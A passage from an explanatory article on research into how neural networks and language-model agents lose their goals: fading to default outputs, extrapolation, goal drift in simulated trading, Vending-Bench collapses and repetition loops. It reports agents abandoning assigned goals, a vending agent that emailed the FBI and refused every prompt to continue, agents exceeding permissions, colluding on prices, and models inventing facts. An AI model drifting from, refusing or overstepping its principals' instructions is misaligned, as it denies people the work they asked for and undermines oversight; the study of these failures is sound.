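3. The next layer receives a weaker signal and weakens it further, so the loss builds up with depth.
4. The biases do not depend on the input. By the last layers they determine most of the output.
5. The output that the biases produce alone is close to the optimal constant solution.

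Kang and colleagues checked these steps on networks trained on handwritten digits and on small photographs, using rotated or noisy versions of the images. In the later layers, Wφ became smaller as the rotation or noise increased, and less of φ lay in the directions that the weights respond to. The output they calculated for a zero signal at a late layer closely matched the optimal constant solution. Some of their models predicted a variance as well as an average, and the predicted variance grew with the shift, so the networks were not simply producing smaller numbers.

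They supported the explanation with proofs for a simplified network that sorts inputs into two classes. Training very deep and wide networks of this kind pushes each layer's weights towards a single direction, so a signal that is not aligned with this direction nearly vanishes. The final bias depends only on the training examples nearest the boundary between the classes. It approximates the best constant output if those examples have the same mix of classes as the whole training set, but the proofs do not guarantee that they do.

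Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set is by training a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples. The score is the average probability the classifier gives to test examples coming from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the classifier cannot tell the two sets apart, and 1 means it always can. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set made up of one common type of training example would score high because it is easy to recognise, even though the network would probably handle it well.

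They trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of text:

- small photographs of ten kinds of object, tested with artificial corruptions;
- ImageNet, a large photograph collection, tested on sketches and artistic renditions;
- product images of household objects, tested on photographs, clip art and art;
- skin lesions, tested on patients from another country;
- faces, tested with blurring;
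- two sets of photographs, one of living and one of non-living things, tested on new subtypes of the same classes;
- Amazon reviews, tested on reviews by other users.

Predictions generally moved closer to the constant as the score rose. The evidence from the reviews is weaker than the rest, because Kang and colleagues kept only test reviews that the network misclassified, to enlarge the shift. A network is probably less sure of the reviews it gets wrong, so its predictions for them would tend to be nearer the constant anyway.

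There were two exceptions. The first was adversarial images, which an attacker alters to make a classifier fail. These were easier to distinguish from the training digits, but the network's predictions for them were further from the constant, and its internal signals were larger than normal. Kang and colleagues suggest that the attack aligns the input more closely with the network's weights. The second was a network that estimated people's ages. Its estimates rose as the researchers added speckled noise to the faces, possibly because it had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. So a network's response may grow when an unfamiliar input exaggerates a feature it learned to respond to. The agent in the mazes full of keys may be a similar case, because its tendency to seek keys did not fade.

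### When the default is cautious

Whether fading is safe depends on what the constant answer is. Kang and colleagues tested this on a task where a system could classify a photograph or abstain. A correct answer scored +1, a wrong answer −4, and abstaining 0.

One kind of network predicted the reward for each option, and the system took the option with the highest prediction. With ten equally common classes, any given class is right for one photograph in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, while the average for abstaining is 0. A network whose predictions have fully reverted to these averages will therefore abstain.

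A smooth change in the predictions can produce a sudden change in what the system does. Suppose the predicted reward for the correct class falls in a straight line from +1 to −3.5 as a photograph gets noisier. The system switches from answering to abstaining when the prediction drops below 0, two-ninths of the way down. Different photographs reach this point at different levels of noise, so the share of abstentions over a test set rises gradually, as it did in the experiment.

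An ordinary classifier behaves differently because no training example has "abstain" as its correct answer. Its probabilities fade towards 0.1 for every class, and it picks whichever class is slightly ahead. In tests on four datasets, the classifier almost never abstained. The reward predictor earned about as much reward as the classifier on familiar images and increasingly more as the images became less familiar. Kang and colleagues also built a reference system that knew the reward rule and could adjust its confidence using the unfamiliar images. The reward predictor's rewards were much closer to this system's than to the classifier's. Kang and colleagues do not claim that the reward predictor beats the best existing methods for deciding when to abstain.

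The cautious default comes from both the rewards and the training data. If a share p of the training photographs belongs to one class, the average reward for naming that class is p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, which is above 0 when p is greater than 0.8. If more than 80% of the photographs had shown cars, the same network would tend to answer "car" when shown something unrecognisable.

### Networks that extend a straight line

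The opposing account starts from the shape of the function a network computes. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a linear function within each. The outermost regions extend indefinitely, so the network continues its last linear piece as inputs move farther from the data.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for two-layer ReLU networks under idealised training, with infinitely many units and infinitesimally small training steps. As an input v is multiplied by a growing number t, the network's output approaches a straight line in t, and its slope comes within ε of the final slope once t is of order 1/ε. In experiments with ordinary networks, the predictions became almost linear just outside the training range, so networks trained on squares, cosines and square roots extrapolated badly. Networks trained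 on a linear function can extrapolate it correctly if the training data extend in every direction from the origin.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the failure with networks trained to compute x² for x between −3 and 3. The curve has a slope of about 6 at x = 3, so a ReLU network continues roughly as 6x − 9. At x = 6 this gives 27, while the true value is 36, and the gap keeps growing. The network also moves away from the best constant answer, which is 3, the average of x² over the training range. A network with GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU, returned about 1,100 at x = 200, where the true value is 40,000. With sigmoid units, whose outputs are bounded, the predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, still far from the best constant.

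Straight-line continuation can be correct when the true rule is made of straight pieces. For example, a ReLU network trained on a range around zero extrapolates the absolute value of x with almost no error. But it would fail on a sawtooth with fifty teeth if the training data covered only three, because the data would not show where the other teeth are.

Rocha and colleagues accept Kang and colleagues' results and limit their own claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalization layers, which rescale signals inside a network. This limit does not fully separate the two accounts, because Kang and colleagues found the same weakening of signals in networks without normalization, and their reward predictors also had unbounded outputs. A bounded output does not guarantee a return to the default either. Rocha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ReLU classifiers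 can become arbitrarily confident far from their data.

Whether a network fades to a default or diverges may depend more on how the input changes than on the type of output. Xu and colleagues make the input larger along a fixed direction. Rotating or blurring a picture, by contrast, changes its pattern but keeps its pixel values within the usual range, and the proofs of Kang and colleagues assume inputs of limited size. Suppose a tiny network computes 2x₁ + 0.5 from two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ was always near 0 in training. The unfamiliar input (0, 1) gives 0.5, which is the bias alone, while another unfamiliar input, (10, 0), gives 20.5. One network can therefore fade under one shift and diverge under another. However, neither group compared the two kinds of shift in the same trained network.

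Rocha and colleagues consider reversion in some respects more dangerous than divergence, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling answer than an extreme one. This seems right for a system that reports a number, such as a patient's expected blood pressure, but less convincing for a system that can abstain, where reversion produces a visible refusal.

### What fading would mean for an agent

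Kang and colleagues left multi-step agents for future work, so applying their result to an agent's actions is an inference. The constant answer an agent defaulted to would depend on how it learned.

An agent trained by imitation predicts what a demonstrator would do next, so its default prediction is the frequency of each action in the demonstrations. Suppose people drove the delivery robot forward 85% of the time, turned it 13% and braked 2%. If its behaviour faded completely to the default and it sampled from its predictions, it would choose actions at random in those proportions, whatever lay ahead. It would have no target, because its movements would not depend on its location or the address.

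An agent that predicts the total reward for each action and takes the best would default to the action with the highest average reward in its training data. Suppose a robot earns 1 for driving forward, or −50 if it collides, and 0 for stopping. If 1% of the forward moves in the training data ended in collisions, driving forward averages 0.99 − 0.50 = 0.49, so the robot would drive forward by default. It would stop by default only if more than one forward move in 51 had ended in a collision. Careful demonstrators cause few collisions, so training on their driving could give the robot a reckless default.

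Divergence would also tend to make an agent repeat one action. If each action's predicted reward becomes linear as the input grows, the action with the steepest upward slope eventually has the highest predicted reward, by an increasing margin. That action would depend on the direction of the shift, whereas a fully faded agent would take the same action everywhere. An agent that outputs probabilities would put nearly all its probability on one action, while a faded imitator would keep the mixture of actions it learned from its demonstrator.

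A default can also look like a wrong goal. In the coin game, moving right was probably the best single action to take without seeing the screen. An agent that had fully faded to this default would run right, as the real agent did, but it would run into obstacles and enemies. The real agent avoided these, so its responses to the screen had not faded. A tester who recorded only the direction of travel could not have told the two agents apart.

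Fading may also affect only part of an agent's behaviour. If a maze has familiar walls but an unfamiliar object, the signals from the walls should stay strong while the signal from the object weakens. The agent might then still be able to navigate the maze but no longer have a goal to head for.

### Measuring skill and pursuit separately

The maze agents of Brown and Young give some support to the idea that pursuit weakens as objects become less familiar. Agents generally did not pursue most of the objects in the tests, which included a colour and two shapes that no agent had trained to reach. Agents whose training goals covered more colours and shapes pursued more objects. Brown and Young fitted a model in which each object has a value v, and an agent that meets the object alone reaches it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−v)). Training on one object raises the value of others according to how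 similar the network's responses to them are. Their fitted parameters give these values for an agent trained only on a red cross:

| Object | What it shares with the red cross | Value v | Modelled chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Colour and shape | 1.43 | 0.81 |
| Green cross | Shape | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Red circle | Colour | −1.32 | 0.21 |
| Green circle | Neither | −1.92 | 0.13 |

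These frequencies are calculated from the model, not measured. They suggest that pursuit of the green circle falls back to about 0.14, the model's starting value before any training. The decline is uneven because changing the colour matters much less than changing the shape. The counts behind the model don't distinguish lost interest from lost skill, so the model can't either.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* measures skill and pursuit separately. It trained agents to reach cheese that was nearly always in one corner of a maze, and varied the share of training mazes with the cheese elsewhere from 0.001% to 10%. With the standard training method, the agents kept their ordinary skill, doing well at every share when the cheese was in the corner. When it was elsewhere, they tended to go to the corner unless the share was around 10%. In a similar maze, where the cheese usually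 lay on a dish, placing it off the dish in 1% of training mazes was enough for the agents to pursue the cheese.

Because the share describes the training mix, this experiment shows how much varied training an agent needs, but not how one finished agent behaves as test mazes move further from training. A further test came closer to showing this. The researchers tested agents on 122 versions of one maze layout that differed only in the position of the cheese, and some agents did badly at particular positions. However, the researchers recorded only the reward for each position and used one training run per setting, so these results cannot show whether an agent that did badly had got lost or gone to the corner.

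A direct experiment would start with many agents trained to reach a red cross. The tester would change the cross from red to green in ten small steps while keeping the walls as they were, then change the texture of the walls in ten steps while keeping the cross red, and then combine the two changes. At each combination, the tester would measure three things:

- Skill: how much extra training the agent needs before it reaches the cross reliably.
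- Pursuit: how often it heads for the cross without extra training, and whether it follows when the tester moves the cross.
- Default: how closely its action frequencies match those from training, regardless of what is on the screen.

If pursuit falls while the agent still needs little extra training, the target has faded but the skill remains. If the agent needs much more training at the point where pursuit falls, the failure is at least partly one of capability. The tester would have to plot each agent separately to avoid mistaking sudden switches in individual agents for a smooth decline.

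The default measure would also help distinguish the two accounts of extrapolation. If the agents' signals fade, their action frequencies should approach those from training and become similar in all unfamiliar mazes. If their outputs diverge, each agent should become nearly certain of one action, and that action should depend on the kind of shift.

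## Goals that weaken during a long task

A language-model agent can also gradually depart from its assigned goal during a long task, even when its surroundings stay much the same. This is called goal drift. For example, the website assistant began by working on loading times and ended up rewriting documentation. The network stays the same during the task, but its context changes. The context is the text the network receives at each step, which consists of its instructions, the results of its actions and its own earlier output.

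An agent that held the wrong goal from the start can look in a log like one whose goal drifted. Such an agent will usually depart from the assigned goal in its first steps, so a tester can check for this by looking at the beginning of the run.

An agent can also lose its instructions. Long histories can exceed the amount of text a model can process, so many agents use compaction, in which a language model periodically summarises the history. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes agents that reliably refused a prohibited action while the rule was in their context, then performed it after a summary left the rule out. Putting the rule back should fix this kind of failure. In drift, by contrast, the agent departs from an instruction it can still read.

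The third possibility is a justified change of plan. The assistant might stop compressing images because its measurements show that the database is the slow part, but it is still pursuing the original goal. Drift is harder to recognize when a useful step goes on too long. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift as a temporary subgoal that comes to dominate the overall task, and gives the example of a search agent that keeps searching a topic after it has found what it needs. Its first searches were correct and its later ones look just like them, so a tester can't identify the drift from any single action.

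### A stock-trading test

In the main experiment on goal drift, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025, *Technical Report*) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each time step is a quarter of a year. The agent receives news, forecasts and a budget, and uses software tools to look up companies' carbon emissions and to buy and sell stocks. Its instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions. The fast-growing stocks all have high emissions, so every purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other.

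In the first version of the test, the agent comes under pressure for 30 quarters. It reads articles about rival funds that succeed by doing the opposite, and emails from unhappy clients and colleagues. Unrelated technical requests distract it. Once it starts to drift, it also sees articles praising the new direction. None of these messages contains an instruction to change its goal.

The score compares the agent with the same model working without pressure:

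GD = φ(baseline) − φ(test), or 0 if this is negative

Here φ is the share of the available budget the agent invests in stocks that suit its assigned goal. If the share is 80% in the baseline and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. Arike and colleagues ran 20 pairs of runs for each setting and averaged the scores. Replacing negative scores with zero before averaging makes random variation look like slight drift. For example, if an agent's share were equally likely to be 0.1 above or below its baseline, its average score would be 0.05.

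All four models drifted when the prompt only stated the goal. When the goal was profit, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had drift scores between 0.5 and 0.6, while the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9. When the goal was low emissions, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A prompt that called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other nearly eliminated drift in every model. Some of the high scores may therefore reflect the models' judgement about what the fund wanted. A human manager whose clients kept writing about polluted groundwater might also conclude that the instruction "maximise profits" had exceptions.

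In the second version, the agent's final goal is to minimise emissions, but its instructions tell it to maximise profit first, until the fund reaches $5 billion in assets. It has to check the total itself and, once the fund passes the threshold, switch goals and sell its high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the profit phase from 2 to 64 quarters, and the longest averaged about 91,000 tokens. They then scored the next 10 quarters, using the stronger prompt throughout.

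All the models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, or about 15,000 tokens, even without pressure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, including runs of more than 100,000 tokens, and only occasionally failed to sell the old ones. The other models also did worse at selling than at buying. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost perfectly without pressure, but kept more of its high-emission stocks after longer profit phases.

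Each model's 20 runs continued from a single recorded profit phase, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent runs. Arike and colleagues also say the task is too easy for reliably measuring drift in models as strong as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and advise against using it to compare newer models.

### Length, imitation and reasoning

Arike and colleagues tested several explanations by changing what the agent's context contained when the scored quarters began:

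- **Length.** They replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token. Drift was much lower than before for every model, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's failures to sell.
- **A complicated portfolio.** They deleted the history but left the agent its instructions and its stocks. This produced almost no drift in purchases and no clear increase with the length of the profit phase.
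- **Imitation.** They kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had written or done with a repeated sentence of random characters. Drift rose with the number of these sentences, and the models that had drifted most in the original test were also the most affected.
- **Reasoning about the goal.** They made GPT-4o mini continue from a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the other way round. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it had on its own text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet started to buy some wrong stocks. Large differences between the two models remained, and most of the changes were not statistically significant.

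They conclude that agents drift mainly because they imitate patterns in their own earlier text. This would explain why the stronger prompt worked in the first version of the test but was not enough in the second. An agent under pressure can keep to its goal by repeating its first correct decisions, but an agent that has to switch goals has no example of the new behavior in its history to imitate.

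The evidence for imitation is only suggestive, as Arike and colleagues acknowledge, because most of the correlations behind it rest on five points each and are not significant. The random sentences also test something slightly different from drift, since an agent that copied them would stop using its tools, buy nothing, and receive the maximum score without having pursued profit.

Another explanation is that instructions lose influence as the text after them grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work that found models departing from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation and suggested this as the cause. The test with a single repeated token counts against this explanation, though a block of identical tokens may compete with the instructions much less than real emails do.

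*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also found that context length alone does not explain the decline. Each doubling of the number of steps cut the odds of completing a task by about a third, whether or not the researchers padded the context. When they compressed it, each doubling halved the odds. Success fell at about the same rate when they put all the steps into a single prompt, so the decline did not depend on the model imitating its earlier turns. A chain of dependent steps can fail simply because the model can make a mistake at each one, and this decline probably has more to do with skill than with goals.

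### Drift inherited from another agent

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the profit version of the original test for 30 quarters with GPT-4o mini and seven newer models or variants, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. Only GPT-4o mini drifted by more than a small amount.

They then took a 30-quarter run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had each of the other models take over for 10 more quarters. The instructions still called for profit, but the history showed an agent buying low-emission stocks. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The "thinking" versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reason at length before acting, usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. All the models started from the same run,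 so a different one could change the ranking. Most models' results also varied considerably between repetitions.

When the history included a 32-quarter first phase and a failure to switch, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within 10 quarters. Most of the other models invested new money in the right stocks but kept the wrong ones. In a related run, Qwen3-235B correctly stated that it should now maximise profit and listed two holdings as poor performers, but kept them because it had not been told to sell.

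Menon and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to put its developer's instructions above a user's is a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. They gave each model a profit goal in the system prompt (the instructions that a developer sets), then a user message that told it to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, which resisted drift, followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it was among the models most prone to inheriting drift. The Gemini models usually obeyed the user, yet they did better than Qwen3-235B in other tests.

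Drift also depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, models were assigned the goal of putting insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while under pressure to treat the sickest first. After taking over from a drifting agent, most models returned completely to the assigned goal, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift when the history contained pressure but no switch of goals. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than trading. Drift in this setting means moving towards what most doctors would do, so a drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, not whether the departure was bad.

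### How a small departure can grow

These results suggest a feedback process. An agent makes one decision that doesn't fit its goal, perhaps because of a persuasive email. The decision stays in the agent's context as an example of how it behaves, which makes similar decisions more likely, and each of those adds another example.

Suppose an agent's chance of departing from its goal in any quarter is 2%, plus 0.9 times the share of earlier quarters in which it departed. After 30 correct quarters, its chance is still 2%. One departure in those 30 quarters would raise it to 5%, and 15 would raise it to 47%. If the agent took over a record of 30 straight departures, it would start at 92%, compared with 2% if it started with no record. Early departures matter most in this example because the record is short. A departure in the first quarter gives a 92% chance of another in the second. A real AI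 model may give more weight to recent text, which would make late departures more dangerous than they are here.

The same process can keep an agent on course, since correct decisions also become examples. This may help explain why a clearer prompt at the start has a lasting effect.

None of these studies showed the whole process in one agent. In Arike and colleagues' second test, the history showed an agent correctly pursuing a temporary goal, and in Menon and colleagues' test, another model wrote the history. A more direct experiment would take a run that drifted, replace only the first few departures with correct decisions, and rerun the rest from that point. If the later drift mostly disappeared, the early departures probably caused it. If the drift returned at the same rate, the pressure probably caused it.

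One proposed remedy is to store the plan outside the model's text. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, Arjmandi (2026) used ordinary program code to store the plan of an agent playing a video game. The agent never abandoned the plan when the code was in place, but abandoned it at essentially every step without the code. However, the agent couldn't see the plan in the runs without the code, which made abandoning it almost inevitable. The comparison used three runs with the code and three without, all on one game, and no agent completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs.

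### Abrupt loss of the task

Other long runs fail suddenly. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave language models a simulated vending machine to run, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers, orders by email, sets prices and sends a helper to stock the machine. Each job is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages and uses about 25 million tokens. The agent sees only the most recent 30,000 tokens, though it can keep notes.

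The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its worst run it sold nothing. Every model had runs that went off course, usually because the agent read a delivery date in an email and assumed the goods had arrived that morning, when they were due later in the day. When its helper could not find them, the agent treated the error as a crisis instead of waiting, as a person would have.

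In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the agent searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee continued, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. It then refused every prompt to continue, and eventually stopped replying. In the worst run of OpenAI's o3-mini, by contrast, the model began writing out its next action as a sentence instead of in the format the software required, and it did nothing else for about 1,300 messages. The actions it described were sensible, so it seems to have kept its goal but lost the ability to act on it.

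| | Gradual drift in the trading task | Collapse in Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Usual trigger | Persuasive messages, or a history of pursuing another goal | A false belief that an order has arrived |
| Skills | The agent still trades | Stocking fails first, and some agents stop using their tools |
| New target | The rival goal, at least in part | A refund, closing the business, or none that is clear |
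| Recovery | Common in some newer models | Rare |

The collapses are also partly gradual. Claude 3.5 Sonnet first searched for emergency help about 200 messages before its final refusal, and each email took the previous one's story further. Claude 3.5 Haiku demanded a refund from a supplier every day, at first giving 30 days' notice and eventually one second. Feedback could also explain this escalation, starting from a factual mistake instead of a small departure. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of useless replies when it reread a delivery email, which was not part of its own account of events, and noticed the date.

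A full context window does not explain the collapses. Across nine models, the day an agent stopped selling had almost no correlation (0.167) with the day its context filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped on average 51 days after its context filled up.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, has since released a harder version. It covers a full simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and delays, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), the company showed Claude Opus 4.7 finishing with the most money, ahead of GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. In August, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported a contest in which Claude Opus 5 averaged $11,182. The agents it describes coordinated prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut a minimum price it had suggested, but they were still running their businesses. These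 models probably lose track of the task abruptly much less often than those of early 2025 did. But average balances can't show how many runs collapsed, and *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer vending test, notes that final outcomes reveal little about why agents fail.

### What an agent wants halfway through

An agent partway through drift might still have the old goal, have adopted the new one, be pursuing a mixture of the two, or have no goal that explains its choices. A drift score can't distinguish these. Menon and colleagues score each quarter as

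GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / T

where S is the money in stocks that suit the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that don't, and T is the total budget. An agent that always splits its money evenly scores 0.5. So does an agent that buys nothing, because S and M are both zero. If half of an agent's runs stay entirely on the assigned goal and half switch entirely to the rival, its average is also 0.5. Arike and colleagues' score has a further problem, because it covers all the investments made so far. If an agent with a steady budget buys perfectly for 15 quarters and then switches completely, its score climbs to 0.25 by quarter 20 and 0.5 by quarter 30, which looks like gradual drift.

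The agents' own statements of their goals give some evidence of a mixture. Arike and colleagues asked each agent at the end of a run to state the goal it was following. After a switch without pressure, agents that no longer stated the assigned goal almost always described a blend of profit and low emissions. Under pressure, some stated the rival goal outright. One Claude 3.5 Haiku agent accurately recounted both phases of its instructions and then wrote that it was now maximising returns, so it had not forgotten its instructions. In at least one GPT-4o run, the question itself led the agent to recommend selling its worst polluters, which suggests that the assigned goal was still available and that a reminder was enough to bring it back.

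The agents' actions look less like a blend of goals. In another of Menon and colleagues' experiments, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters before the researchers rewrote its system prompt to call for low emissions. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other perfectly. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently stayed with profit, while the other models usually switched.

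The agents whose purchases fit their assigned goal but who kept stocks that didn't are a different case. Keeping those stocks fits a habit of leaving things alone. The instruction may have affected what they bought but not what they kept. This is a simpler account than a weighted mixture of goals, which would imply that they wanted some of each.

In a published transcript from Arike and colleagues' test, an agent that was supposed to minimise emissions decided to put half its budget into two solar companies and half into two oil companies. The oil stocks were not on sale that quarter, so half the budget stayed unspent. This comes closer to a true mixed failure, even within one quarter, because the agent was pursuing two goals and had also misread the list of stocks.

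An even split is odd behaviour for an agent with a weighted goal. Suppose an agent weighs growth and cleanliness equally, on scales from 0 to 10. A clean stock with growth 2 and cleanliness 7 averages 4.5, and a dirty one with growth 8 and cleanliness 0 averages 4, so the agent should spend everything on the clean one. If the dirty stock's growth rose to 10, its average would be 5, and the agent should switch to it entirely. A tester could vary the growth rates and look for this switch. An agent that keeps dividing its money in half whatever the rates are is either following a habit or valuing balance for its own sake. A tester cannot separate these cases with the trading task, because it always keeps a large gap between the growth of clean and dirty stocks.

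The answers to the three questions about skills, targets and stability change as an agent drifts during a run. Early on, the skills are intact and the assigned goal explains the behaviour. In the middle, most of the skills remain, but the best explanation may be two targets or a target plus a habit. Late in the run, a stable rival goal may explain all of the behaviour, as in goal misgeneralization. In a Vending-Bench collapse, the agent may have no target at all by the last stage.

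*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that exceed their permissions during multi-step tasks. Tasks that produced a violation at least once did so in an average of about 83–86% of four repeated runs. That kind of drift depends mostly on the task and the model. The inherited drift that Menon and colleagues measured was much less consistent, and the same model with the same history could recover in one run but not in the next.

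## Behaviour with no target: repetition loops, anomalous tokens and degenerate text

A drifting agent moves towards a different target, but the model that broke off its bread recipe and kept repeating "knead the dough" had no target. The repetition results from how language models produce text.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The tokens come from a fixed list called the vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. At each step, the network processes the text so far and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. A separate procedure, called decoding, picks one token and adds it to the text, and the network then processes the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the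 choice is, and a temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The text ends when decoding picks a token that marks the end or when the text reaches a length limit. A model in a repetition loop usually runs to the limit.

### How a repetition sustains itself

In 2020, Holtzman and colleagues drew wide attention to repetitive output, which they called "text degeneration". They showed that greedy decoding can produce incoherent or repetitive text and proposed nucleus sampling, which picks the next token at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a set threshold, such as 0.9. They also noticed that a repeated phrase could become more probable each time it appeared.

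Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), a different group from the Xu and colleagues who studied extrapolation, measured this effect in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia text, then fed it 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words, each repeated 100 times. After a single earlier copy, more than 90% of the tokens were more probable than they had been the first time. The probability kept rising with further copies until it levelled off. For sentences that were probable to begin with, it rose faster and levelled off at a high value after a few copies. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, so a model is especially prone to repeating its own output.

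The model can't have learned to repeat sentences from frequent examples, because only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text repeat the one before. Xu and colleagues suggest that it learned to copy whatever followed the same words earlier in the text. This shortcut is useful for names and set phrases that recur in a long article. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a survey by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes the parts of a network that seem to implement it. Some components find an earlier occurrence of the current text and pass on what came next. Neurons in the middle layers detect a repeated pattern, and neurons in later layers strengthen the copying.

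A short calculation shows how much the ceiling matters. Suppose the chance that the model repeats a sentence once more has settled at p. The chance of exactly n more repeats is pⁿ(1 − p), so the average number is

Σ n · pⁿ(1 − p) = p / (1 − p)

On average, the model writes the sentence 1 more time if p is 0.5, 9 more times if p is 0.9, and 99 more times if p is 0.99. A small rise in p therefore adds many more repeats when p is already close to 1.

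These probabilities are for a whole sentence, but the network generates one token at a time. If each token of a ten-token sentence has probability 0.99, the whole sentence has probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90, which gives about 9 more repeats on average. Getting about 99 more repeats takes a probability of 0.999 per token. Greedy decoding is more prone to loops because it always picks the most probable token. If that token continues the loop at every step, even with a probability of only 0.6, the loop runs to the length limit.

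A long text can be likely to enter a loop even if each sentence is unlikely to start one. Suppose a sentence has a 0.1 chance of an immediate repeat after its first appearance, 0.5 after its second, 0.8 after its third, and a ceiling of 0.9 after that. A new sentence then reaches the ceiling with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.04. In a text with 100 new sentences, the chance that at least one reaches it is about 98%.

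### Running out of facts

Xu and colleagues supplied the first copies themselves, so their experiment shows what keeps a loop going, not what starts one. In *From Loops to Oops* (2024), Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues propose that loops begin when a model lacks the knowledge to continue well. They treat repetition as one of several fallback behaviours, along with patterned text and invented facts.

Their main test used 95 questions, each with at most 15 correct answers. Each prompt began a list of 25 answers, such as "25 colors" in the Olympic rings, which have five. The model therefore had to fill at least ten places in every list with something other than a new correct answer. They marked the first appearance of each entry as correct or invented and any later appearance as a repetition. They tested open models from four families (Pythia, OLMo, Llama 2 and Llama 3), mostly with greedy decoding.

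The models almost always gave correct answers first, then invented ones, then repeats of earlier entries. The decline was more gradual when they wrote biographies of obscure people. Ivgi and colleagues measured repetition by dividing the number of different tokens in a text by its length. This ratio was typically 0.7 to 0.8 for Wikipedia biographies, but it fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens in the weaker models' texts. Before the models repeated anything word for word, they wrote patterned text, such as rewordings of earlier statements or sentences that differed only in a name.

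The same fallbacks appeared in the opposite order as models got stronger. Small models, and large ones early in training, mostly repeated themselves. With more parameters or more training, models gave more correct answers, but their wrong answers shifted from repetition to invention. Further training to follow instructions usually had a similar effect. The shift was clearest on questions about made-up names, such as a request to list manga by an artist who does not exist. On these questions, Pythia models with fewer than one billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, larger ones invented over 30%, and none declined to answer.

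The order within one answer is weaker evidence about the cause than the made-up names. By the twentieth entry, a model has run out of facts, but it has also written a long, regular list, which encourages copying regardless of which facts it can recall. With a made-up artist, there is nothing to recall even for the first entry.

When the prompt no longer asked for 25 answers, larger Pythia models still repeated fewer entries than smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4) and invented more (6.2 against 2.9). Raising the temperature reduced repetition but increased inventions and lost some correct answers. If the correct token has probability 0.51, for example, greedy decoding always picks it, while sampling misses it about half the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and Ivgi and colleagues note that commercial products often add checks, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

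### Loops in reasoning and document-reading models

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from an American school mathematics contest, with 20 attempts per problem at each temperature. They counted an attempt as a loop if some run of 30 consecutive tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, the smallest model in one family looped in 76% of attempts and the largest in 37%. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on answers from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of attempts, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of attempts on hard problems and 13% on easy ones.

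If the small model had copied its teacher perfectly, it would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the extra loops to errors in learning, and they use an artificial task to show how such errors cause loops. A walker moves from a start point to a junction with n branches, only one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, the walker steps towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3. A model that cannot tell the branches apart gives each one a probability of 0.7/n and the return 0.3. With two branches, each gets 0.35, so greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable move, picks one of them. With three or more, the return is the most probable move, so the walker goes back to the start every time it reaches the junction.

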